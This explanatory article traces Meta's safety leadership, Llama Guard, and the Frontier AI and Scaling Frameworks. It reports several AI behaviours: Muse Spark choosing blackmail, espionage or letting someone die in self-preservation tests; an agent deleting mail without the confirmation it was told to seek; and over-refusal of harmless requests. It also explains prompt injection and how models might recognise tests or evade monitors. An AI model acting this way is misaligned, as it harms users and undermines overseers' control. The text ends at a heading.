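# Who has led safety and alignment work at Meta GenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

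## Purple Llama and Llama Guard: safety work in Meta's generative AI group, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 Meta released its large language models under the name Llama, and in April 2026 it launched a successor line called Muse. The teams that try to make these models safe have had several names. Much of their work has been trust and safety, which means keeping a product from producing or enabling harmful content. Alignment research, which tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, became prominent later. Meta has never published a full list of who led this work, so identifying the leaders depends on author lists, conference programmes, news reports and the recollections of former staff.

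FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, is the oldest of the organisations involved. Yann LeCun directed it until 2018, and Joelle Pineau headed it from 2023 until she left in 2025, according to Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach, is stepping down* (2025). By June 2026 its head was Rob Fergus, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta formed GenAI, its generative AI group, in February 2023, Reuters reported later that year. Ahmad Al-Dahle ran it. GenAI, not FAIR, led the development of Llama 3, according to Analytics India Magazine.

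In 2025 Meta split GenAI into a product group and a unit for "AGI (artificial general intelligence) foundations". PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts* attributes the change to a wish for faster launches. By then eleven researchers had left since the original Llama paper, after an average of more than five years each, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. On 30 June 2025 Meta announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which brought the model, product and research teams, including FAIR, together under Alexandr Wang as Chief AI Officer.

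The Llama models had open weights, meaning Meta published the trained parameters so that outsiders could download, run and modify them. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can monitor requests, block some of them and quickly replace a filter. When others run Llama on their own machines, Meta cannot see the conversations or recall the model, and the new operators can retrain it to remove the caution Meta trained into it. Meta can still give them advice and tools.

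Meta began with advice to developers, publishing a Responsible Use Guide with Llama 2 in July 2023. According to Meta's *Building generative AI responsibly*, the guide describes layers at which developers can add protection, from the training of the model to its exchanges with users. New America's *Responsible Use* says this places a huge amount of trust in downstream developers, and that even well-meaning ones might struggle.

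### The Responsible AI team and its break-up

Before GenAI existed, Meta had a team called Responsible AI. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of the team in 2018 to curb the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech, and left in 2021. Cristian Canton Ferrer then led the team. The fullest account of Canton's career is *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025), a favorable press release from Canton's next employer, Barcelona Supercomputing Center. According to the release, Canton joined Facebook's Community Integrity division in 2016, then worked on an AI red team founded in 2020 (a red team attacks a system as a hostile user would, to find its weak points), and led Responsible AI from 2021.

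Esteban Arcaute was at some point Senior Director of Responsible AI and later its technical engineering lead, according to *Esteban Arcaute* on The Org, a site that collects professional profiles. Rachad Alao led a Responsible AI effort at Facebook AI as a director of engineering, according to AI Council's *Rachad Alao*, before moving to Google in January 2022.

In an October 2023 statement to the British government for its AI Safety Summit, catalogued in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)*, Meta still spoke of investing in its Responsible AI team. Weeks later it dispersed the team. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023) reports that most members went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson confirmed the move on 18 November, after The Information had broken the story, and said Meta wanted these staff closer to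 the development of its core products and would keep investing in safe AI.

Michael Bennett, responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta may have cut the team because it contributed too little to revenue, or transferred its members to do the same job closer to the engineers. He said either would make managerial sense. Later events fit a transfer better, since at least some of the staff carried on in a group that Meta called GenAI Trust and, after the 2025 reorganisation, in one called MSL Trust. Canton also kept the old title. ELLIS Unimore's *Seminar from Cristian Canton Ferrer* announces a talk by the "Head of Responsible AI at Meta" on 28 January 2025, fourteen months after the break-up. This evidence doesn't settle whether the staff lost independence, because a team inside the group building the product eventually answers to people who want to ship it.

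### Purple Llama

On 7 December 2023, nineteen days after confirming the break-up, Meta launched Purple Llama, an umbrella project for safety tools and tests that outside developers could use for free in research and commercial products. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains that the colour comes from computer security, where a red team attacks, a blue team defends, and "purple teaming" combines the two. Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers who wanted to follow the Responsible Use Guide but lacked the means. It named many partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Nvidia and IBM.

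The launch included two new tools. Llama Guard is a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Bhatt and colleagues (2023) built CyberSec Eval, a set of tests for models that write code, and describe it in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. It measures how often a model suggests insecure code, both when it completes a half-written program and when it writes one on request, and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. For the cyberattack test, the team wrote 1,000 requests, a hundred for each of ten stages of an attack taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue. They ran the tests on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families and found that the more capable models suggested insecure code more often. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) calls this the headline result. The same review describes the series as the longest-running set of cybersecurity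 benchmarks for language models, but criticizes the first release for not reporting how far human raters agreed with one another.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed by how little Meta said about prompt injection when it launched Purple Llama. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. In his note on the launch, *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison reported finding only one mention of prompt injection, in the Responsible Use Guide, which wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, a different attack usually called jailbreaking. He thought prompt injection was far more important than either of the things CyberSec Eval measured, and guessed that Meta had said little about it because its researchers,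 like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

The criticism was fair in substance. The 13 December version of the Llama Guard paper mentions prompt injection only at the end, as a kind of attack that might get past the tool. Meta responded in stages, and later releases of CyberSec Eval tested for prompt injection. In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a small classifier that looks for such attacks. In April 2025 it released a second version along with LlamaFirewall, a framework for protecting AI agents (models that act on a user's behalf with tools such as a browser). The 2024 and 2025 dates come from *Cyrus Nikolaidis*, the personal page of an engineer who worked on these tools.

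*Cybersecurity for Agents* describes the three parts of LlamaFirewall. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text from users and outside sources. AlignmentCheck uses a large Llama model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's original request, to catch an agent that has drifted towards someone else's goal. The third part checks the code that the agent writes for security flaws. LlamaFirewall addresses the attack that Willison had in mind, but it relies on detection and can miss attacks, and Meta did not claim to have made models immune.

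### How Llama Guard works

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, to detect harmful text using rules supplied in each prompt. Older classifiers use a fixed set of categories chosen by their makers. Llama Guard's prompt contains a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, a conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, and the format for the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. Developers can also use the probability the model assigns to the first word as a score, which lets them choose how strict to be.

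Llama Guard treats judging the user's message and judging the assistant's reply as separate tasks, which Inan and colleagues believed no earlier work had done. A single model does both, and only the wording of its instruction changes. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's question "safe" and the assistant's reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning.

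The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. To build the training data, the team took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled everything. The team used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples for training and the rest for testing.

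During training, the team sometimes deleted the category that an example violated from the list of harm categories and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had only memorised what sounds harmful would get these examples wrong, so they push Llama Guard to apply the list it is given. This is why a developer with different rules can write a different list.

The team compared Llama Guard with two existing filtering services, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective, which detects toxic comments. For the main results, the team used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flags. The area under the curve summarizes the trade-off between them, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

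| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own test set, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own test set, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real conversations) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard, because the test examples came from the same pool as the training examples and the same red team had labelled them under the same rules. Some categories were also very small. The whole dataset had 89 user messages about suicide and self-harm, which leaves about 22 for the test. The lower two rows are better evidence. Llama Guard roughly matched OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's own test set, and beat it, with a score of 0.872, when the prompt included two to four examples for each category. It also scored highest on ToxicChat, though its score shows that real conversations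 were hard for all three tools to classify. Inan and colleagues warned that the training data was in English and that they could not promise good results in other languages.

Meta released Llama Guard 3 in July 2024. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues compressed it to 440 megabytes, small enough to run on an ordinary Android phone. A version for images appeared in November 2024.

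The latest version, Llama Guard 4, dates from 29 April 2025. It has twelve billion parameters and classifies text and images together. Its list of categories has grown to fourteen. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. The developers started from Llama 4 Scout, some of whose layers contain one component that handles all text and sixteen specialised ones that share the work. They removed the specialised components and trained the rest of the model as a classifier.

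NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces Meta's results from internal tests of Llama Guard 4 on model replies. In English, the filter caught 69 percent of unsafe replies, four percentage points more than Llama Guard 3, and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones, fewer than Llama Guard 3 had. Across seven other languages it caught 43 percent of unsafe replies, slightly fewer than Llama Guard 3. The largest gain, of twenty points, came on prompts with several images. A developer who relied on this filter alone would miss many unsafe replies, and Meta recommends it as one layer of a larger system.

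### Who led the work

The Llama Guard paper has eleven authors, all from GenAI. Hakan Inan is the first author and the contact author. Madian Khabsa is listed last, a position often given to the senior researcher in this field, though the paper gives no one a title. The acknowledgements thank Canton, Vincent Gonguet, Joe Spisak and Chaya Nayak, among others, for product, technical and organisational support, and list Al-Dahle and Arcaute among the executive sponsors. Sponsorship shows that an executive backed the project, but not that they were a head of safety.

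Canton is the best-documented safety leader of GenAI's first year. In a September 2023 lecture, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, Canton (2023) used Llama 2 as the case study and spent part of the lecture on red teaming it. According to the Barcelona announcement, Canton played a key role in securing successive Llama versions against misuse, bias and attack.

By early 2024, senior leaders at Meta and some of the researchers who had built Llama 2 thought its safeguards had made it too "safe", The Information reported. The model refused, for example, to explain how to kill a car engine. Meta planned to appoint someone within weeks to oversee tone and safety training for Llama 3, according to *Meta plans launch of new AI language model Llama 3 in July* (Priyanka.G and Malik, 2024). That same month, three key people in AI safety left the company, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 3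 is set to release in July*, citing The Information. The public accounts don't identify the appointee.

Rachad Alao returned to Meta from Google in June 2024, according to The Org's *Rachad Alao*. As Senior Director of Engineering, Alao led the Generative AI Trust and Safety organisation, whose remit included the Llama models. Of all the GenAI safety posts, this one has the most clearly stated overall responsibility. Alao also spoke about safety on behalf of the Llama team at an event in October 2024, in a talk titled *Building Responsibly with Llama* (Meta, 2024), and co-authored the paper on Llama Guard for phones.

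Ella Irwin joined in July 2024, after running trust and safety products at X and integrity at the image-generator company Stability AI. Credo AI's *Ella Irwin*, a conference biography, calls Irwin Head of AI Safety at Meta and product leader for generative AI safety. The Org's *Ella Irwin* gives a later title, Head of AI Trust at MSL, but dates it from July 2024, a year before MSL existed. The site has evidently attached the newest title to the starting date. The September 2024 programme of the PyTorch Conference (2024) lists Gonguet as Director, GenAI Trust & Safety. So Alao ran the engineering side, Irwin ran the product side, and Gonguet was a director in the same area, but there is no record of who reported to whom.

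Joe Spisak, whose name comes up often around Llama, had a product job rather than a safety one. He was Director of Product Management for Generative AI, in charge of Llama and its outside partners, according to Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*.

The security work had a different origin. Joshua Saxe joined Meta in the summer of 2022 and applied language models to content moderation before moving to the company's security organisation. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, Saxe (2026) recalls reading the Llama team's internal discussion group and messaging its members about how to start a security workstream, which nobody had assigned. By the end, he was by his own account helping to lead Meta's AI security work. Nikolaidis, whose team contributed the cybersecurity measurements to the Llama 3 paper, moved to MSL in June 2025 and became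 a tech lead for safety evaluations there.

None of the job titles on record for GenAI contains the word "alignment", which first appeared in Summer Yue's title at MSL. GenAI's leaders were responsible for content, misuse and security. Meta's published policy first covered catastrophic risk in the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025.

Three departures are documented by name and by date or destination. Canton left in June 2025 to become associate director of the Barcelona centre. In an interview with Ara, *Cristian Canton*, he gave reasons that had more to do with home than with Meta. He had gone to the United States in 2009 for work and would have preferred to stay in Catalonia. He also praised Europe's regulation and said that people elsewhere were laxer in their hurry to win the race, when sometimes the point was "doing things the right way". That could be read as a comment on Meta,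 though he did not say so.

Nayak, GenAI's director of product management, left for OpenAI after nearly nine years at Meta, during the reshuffle around MSL, according to Outlook Business' *AI Poaching Spree*. Saxe left in February 2026, just after a promotion, to start a company. His memoir is sometimes fond and sometimes scathing. He describes a workplace that measured everything, where people rushed into each new priority, including AI, to advance their careers. He also writes that an employee with a good enough idea could message someone working on a major AI system and be part of the project a week later. His own security workstream began that way, which suggests that some of Meta's safety work depended on who happened to volunteer.

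### The rules for Meta's own chatbots

Purple Llama was for outside developers. Meta's rules for its own chatbots became public in August 2025, when Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's assistant and the chatbots on its social networks. The full Reuters story, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, lists some of what the document permitted. A chatbot could engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual", write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and invent false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer. The document noted that these outputs were not necessarily ideal.

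According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. The permission therefore had the approval of staff whose job is to stop such things. Reuters does not name these people or connect Canton, Alao, Irwin or Gonguet with the approval. It is unclear whether the engineering staff included the Trust and Safety organisation.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", said such conversations should never have been allowed, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Stone said Meta had not changed other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to provide the revised document.

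## The Frontier AI Framework and its 2026 revision: who decides on a release

The chatbot rules governed everyday content. A separate policy covers catastrophes, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Meta published it to meet a commitment made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when Meta and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones). The signatories agreed to set out how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

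Meta released its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, shortly before the next summit, in France. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the company for keeping its commitment. The group found it refreshing that a company known for promoting open-source AI would concede that some models may be too dangerous to release, but complained of omissions and ambiguities in the framework.

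The framework doesn't name an author or anyone else at Meta, so it doesn't show who argued for it inside the company. "A leadership team" approves a model for release, and "senior-level decision-makers" approve the judgement of how much a model would help an attacker. Outsiders could not tell whether either group included anyone from GenAI's Trust and Safety organisation.

### What the 2025 framework required

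Meta started from six outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards. Each had to be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each also had to be "net new", meaning that it could not yet be brought about at that scale, by those attackers or at that cost.

Three of the framework's six risk scenarios involve computers. They are a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and fraud large enough to cause widespread economic damage. The other three involve weapons. In the first, people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. In the second, skilled groups make biological weapons as destructive as known high-impact agents, and in the third, they develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

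For each outcome Meta wrote at least one threat scenario, a path that might lead to it, and listed the abilities a model would need to help. It then sorted models by their "uplift", the help they add to what an attacker already has:

- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario. Meta may release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not make a whole scenario possible. Only a core research team has access, and Meta does not release the model unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
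- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Only a small number of experts have access, and development stops.

The framework left Meta ways to avoid the stop. Meta would pause and check whether an attacker would still face some other obstacle. If so, it would add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and rate the model again, and the rating could drop from critical to high. This is partly reasonable, since removing one of several barriers doesn't cause a catastrophe, but it also let Meta revise the test after a model had failed it. Because the framework's wording also referred to the planned deployment, a model too dangerous to publish with open weights might avoid the critical rating if Meta proposed to offer it only inside a filtered chat product.

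One early reader welcomed a stronger commitment than expected but doubted that "high" and "critical" differ in substance. The reader argued that people have already carried out biological attacks, so a model that lowers the cost would let someone attack who could not have afforded to before. The model "uniquely enables" that person's attack, so any real uplift would be critical and the high category would be empty.

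Meta defined a model as critical if a specified scenario would not occur without it, so the comparison was with scenarios written in advance, not with every conceivable budget. A model that sped up one laboratory step but left an unskilled group unable to finish the work was rated high. This distinction works tolerably for the biological scenarios, which mostly depend on whether a group can succeed at all, but badly for the cyber scenarios, which include attacks at "significantly less" than the black-market price without giving a figure. Meta conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift. In practice, senior decision-makers decided where the line between high and critical lay.

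Another early criticism was that Meta measured uplift against a generous baseline, and the framework's wording supports this. In an uplift study, one group works with the new model while a control group has only existing resources, which Meta defined to include "existing AI models". If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might show little uplift and pass. Although a second source of the same help adds less danger than the first, this rule would loosen Meta's standard each time a competitor carelessly released a dangerous model.

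### The 2026 version, step by step

The second version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is dated 7 April 2026, after MSL had taken over from GenAI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced it the next day as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers more models than the 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, which could have excluded a model that only matched them, although the introduction said "match or exceed". The 2026 framework applies to any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, and to any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

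The process has three stages. In the first, called "anticipate", staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do, how much computing power it will need and how Meta plans to deploy it. They choose a reference class of comparable models, from Meta and elsewhere, and track the new model against it. They also hold workshops with experts to look for new threat scenarios.

In the second stage, "evaluate and mitigate", Meta's teams usually test a version of the model without safeguards to find the upper limit of the danger. The cybersecurity tests, for example, begin with puzzles in which the model must break into a weakly defended system and find a hidden piece of text. A model that solves fewer than 75 percent of the puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each, remains at "moderate or lower". Any other model is provisionally rated "high", and Meta may not deploy it until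 it has been through harder tests, such as taking over a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the risk threshold, and the teams add safeguards and test them.

Meta promises that safeguards will be "sufficiently robust", but some of its example pass marks are low. On BioTIER, a test of requests that could support the development of biological weapons, the model must give a safe response, such as a refusal, at least 80 percent of the time, or at least 40 percent when the tester uses known tricks to get round the safeguards. On Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model acting on its own takes harmful actions, the example limit is 50 percent. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives scores of zero on this test for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta describes its pass marks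 as illustrative, may change them, and requires other evidence as well.

In the third stage, "decide", staff estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Research or product teams review the estimate, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

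### What the revision added

The largest addition is loss of control, which Meta defines as people no longer being able to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and having no feasible way to regain that ability. Because the possible harms are hard to list in advance, Meta focuses on the failure of two means of control. The first, judging a model's safety before deployment, would fail if the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them, or if AI research sped up so much that testing could not keep pace. The second, monitoring a model in use, would fail if the model disabled or learned to evade its monitors.

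Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report with each closed or open release of a frontier model, covering its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment. The report must disclose undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming, and known problems that make the tests a poor guide to real use. For models used internally, Meta will regularly assess the catastrophic risk and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate", but it has not promised to make those summaries public.

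Meta further commits to publishing a model specification that describes how each model should behave, including being honest and accepting being shut down. It also commits to testing models against the specification and publishing the results. In the April report on Muse Spark, Meta still used an internal specification.

The reports are due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", with no deadline in days. Developers could use Muse Wonder from 12 October 2026, the day Meta published *Muse Wonder* (2026). A model card published with it gave the risk ratings, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta said a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon". The wording permits this delay, which meant that outsiders could not examine the full evidence before the model was in use.

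The revision fixed most of the baseline problem. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", and the cyber scenarios compare costs with a world that has no frontier AI. Under those definitions, Meta can no longer excuse a dangerous model of its own by pointing to a competitor's. But the glossary still contains the old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group can use existing AI models.

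### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta lowered the threshold for a high rating and softened the language about what follows from that rating. A model is now rated high if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor. In 2025 the main standard was "uniquely enable", which required the model to be the essential controlling factor. More models should now be rated high, which gives some support to Meta's description of the new version as more rigorous.

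A model is critical if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. This distinguishes "high" from "critical" more clearly than in 2025, since "high" is mainly about whether to release a model and "critical" is largely about whether to work on it at all.

A log at the end of the document shows that Meta changed its rule for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", though the conditions changed less than the label. In 2025 Meta would not develop a critical model further until it had identified adequate mitigations. In 2026 it may continue only once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is stricter on paper. But the table of thresholds in the same document has a looser condition, that catastrophic risks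 be "within acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define there.

The revision also replaces the limit on access to a small number of experts with "heightened access controls", as far as these are technically feasible and commercially practicable. Elsewhere in the document, Meta acknowledges that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires a wider team working with the model. That passage describes something close to a stop in development, but the label allows development to continue, and the person interpreting them would be under pressure to follow the label.

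Meta has not yet had to apply the critical rule in any Muse report. It has handled Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and the variant in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* under the high category. For each, Meta found high risk or could not rule it out before safeguards, and found moderate or lower risk after them.

### Who has the authority

The 2026 version replaces the anonymous leadership team with two named posts. It divides their powers as follows.

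| Power or duty | Holder |
|---|---|
| Assign the risk threshold before safeguards | Chief AI Officer *and* Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Ask for more tests, demand safeguards or approve deployment (section on decisions) | Chief AI Officer *or* Director |
| Approve deployment (section on accountability) | Chief AI Officer |
| Carry out risk assessments and produce the reports | Director |
| Supervise the Director and provide staff, money and computing power | Chief AI Officer |

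The second and third rows conflict. Read literally, the section on decisions lets the Director approve a model alone, while the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The most sensible reading is that either can hold a model back for more work, but only the Chief AI Officer can release it. Even on that reading, the document doesn't explain what would happen if the Director thought a model critical and refused to agree to a lower rating with the Chief AI Officer, who is the Director's boss.

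The Director's supervisor, Alexandr Wang, is Chief AI Officer and leads MSL, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, so the executive who approves a release is also responsible for producing the model. One advantage is that someone who can change a training run or delay a launch is directly answerable for the risk. But the Director has no stated protection from dismissal and no stated right to take an objection to the board, so the post's influence depends heavily on how much dissent Wang will accept.

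Under the framework, teams that train models don't see some of the tests used to rate those models, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. An internal governance function periodically reviews risk management and oversees compliance, and the Board of Directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta doesn't say that either can veto a release under the framework.

Meta also requires a risk review for new launches across the company, which must show that risks are sufficiently mitigated. This is the check most likely to stop a launch, and Meta has been automating parts of its review programme. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that AI now fills in documents in advance, finds relevant legal requirements and catches possible problems. He argues that it makes reviews faster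 and more accurate and strengthens expert judgement. When the automation plans became known, one former employee told NPR, in a report carried by WYSU (2025), that faster reviews seemed almost "self-defeating", since outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously. Another former employee thought more AI was necessary for speed and quality, provided that humans checked it. Neither was speaking about frontier models in particular.

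In April 2026 Meta was still developing a confidential channel for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. All reports will go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so a report of a breach by either executive would go to that executive.

Version 2 was still in force in July 2026, when Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) linked to it, and no later version is known. Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next revision is due by April 2027.

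None of these documents names the Director of Alignment and Risk. The April report on Muse Spark lists the Chief AI Officer and the Director as key decision-makers on the model's risk threshold, without naming either. The July report mentions neither post in its account of governance. The April report lists Summer Yue as the contact for correspondence, without a title, which is not enough to show that Yue was the Director.

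## Summer Yue, Nathaniel Li and the Muse Spark safety reports

Yue joined MSL in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, about a week after Meta announced the organisation. According to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), Yue was previously vice-president of research at Scale AI and before that spent six years at Google DeepMind. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* also lists an earlier post as Scale's director of safety and standards, and a current one as a director at MSL.

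By early 2026 Yue was known as MSL's director of safety and alignment. The similarity to the framework's title "Director of Alignment and Risk" suggests that Yue held that post, but no Meta document connects the two.

Wang ran Scale until Meta paid billions for a stake in the company, a deal described in The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. If Yue was the Director, then the executive who approves releases had already worked for years with the person who assesses their risks. That familiarity may make it easier for them to speak frankly, but it also gives outsiders less reason to treat the risk assessor as an independent check on the executive.

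Julian Michael also moved from Scale to Meta. In April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025) listed Michael as head of Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. On a personal page, Michael now describes working on "AI safety, evaluation, and alignment at Meta", but no source gives Michael a lead title there. The page also lists a research interest in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Michael has helped test one approach to this problem with human participants: debate, in which two sides argue for different answers in front of a judge.

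In February 2026 Yue drew wide attention when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, deleted mail from Yue's inbox. Yue had asked it to suggest messages to delete or archive, and to confirm before acting. It began deleting without confirmation, and Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Yue wrote on X that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to ask first. When someone asked whether this had been a deliberate test or a rookie mistake, Yue said it was a "rookie mistake". Some readers laughed, and others asked what chance ordinary users had if a director of alignment could not control an agent. Because Meta did not make OpenClaw, the episode is poor evidence about Meta's models, but it is a good example of an agent failing without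 any hostile user or hidden goal.

### The teams

Meta credits its Muse Spark reports to two groups, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team". Preparedness means testing for and guarding against capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Job notices also mention a Safety Alignment team. MSL was still expanding its security work in June 2026, when it hired founders of the startup Virtue AI, Axios reported.

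Felix Binder, a research scientist with a background in cognitive science, works on the alignment team. Binder's profile at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, describes an interest in "model psychology and model character". Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, then reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Binder wants to give the model values and an identity early in this process that will survive the later stages, out of concern that long training on tasks could distort a character added at the end.

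This works only if researchers can measure a model's character, which Meta's own tests show is hard. In the April report on Muse Spark, Meta gave the model two personality tests designed around the same traits. The model scored 90.0 percent for openness when it rated itself on a questionnaire, but 54.8 percent when it had to choose between courses of action in described situations. In a separate test, its actions matched its stated beliefs in 77.5 percent of cases and went against them in most of the rest. Meta suggests that training may shape how a model talks about itself separately from how it behaves. If so, asking a model about its values is a weak way to check whether early training has worked.

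### Muse Spark: the April report

Meta launched Muse Spark, MSL's first large language model, on 8 April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta presented its safety report on the model the same day, but the full document is dated 28 April, so outsiders didn't have the final version until twenty days after the model's release.

Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark did not have open weights, and at first people could use it only through the Meta AI assistant. The testers therefore assumed that no attacker would retrain it and left that attack out of the assessment.

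The most serious finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to an attack, so it rated the model "high". One of the tests behind this judgement, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments with viruses. Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent and Llama 4 Maverick, from GenAI's last generation of models, scored 26.1 percent, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

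Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over time. It rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". On BioTIER, the test of requests related to biological weapons, the deployed assistant responded safely 98 percent of the time, above the framework's example pass mark of 80 percent. Meta withheld most details of the other safeguards to avoid helping people evade them, which is sensible but means outsiders can check only part of its case.

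Meta fully assessed only two of its three chemical and biological outcomes, those involving known weapons. It believed that Muse Spark might pose similar risks for the third, in which skilled groups develop new biological weapons, but put off a full assessment until a future deployment required one.

Meta rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower even before safeguards. The weakest result was on Agentic Misalignment. In this test, the model works as an email agent in a simulated company and learns that its goal is threatened or that someone plans to replace it. It can protect itself only through blackmail, espionage or letting someone die. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7 percent of 234 samples.

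That score was just under the framework's example limit of 50 percent, and the upper end of its margin of error was 52.5 percent. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, so it could have chosen the number to fit the result, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Meta argued that the assistant could not yet act on its own in the way the test assumes, and that the scenarios are unrealistic because they offer no ethical way for the model to keep its goal.

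The safeguards led to refusals of harmless requests, similar to those people had complained about with Llama 2. Muse Spark alone refused 11.0 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, and the assistant built on it refused 30.3 percent in its default mode.

### Why evaluation awareness matters

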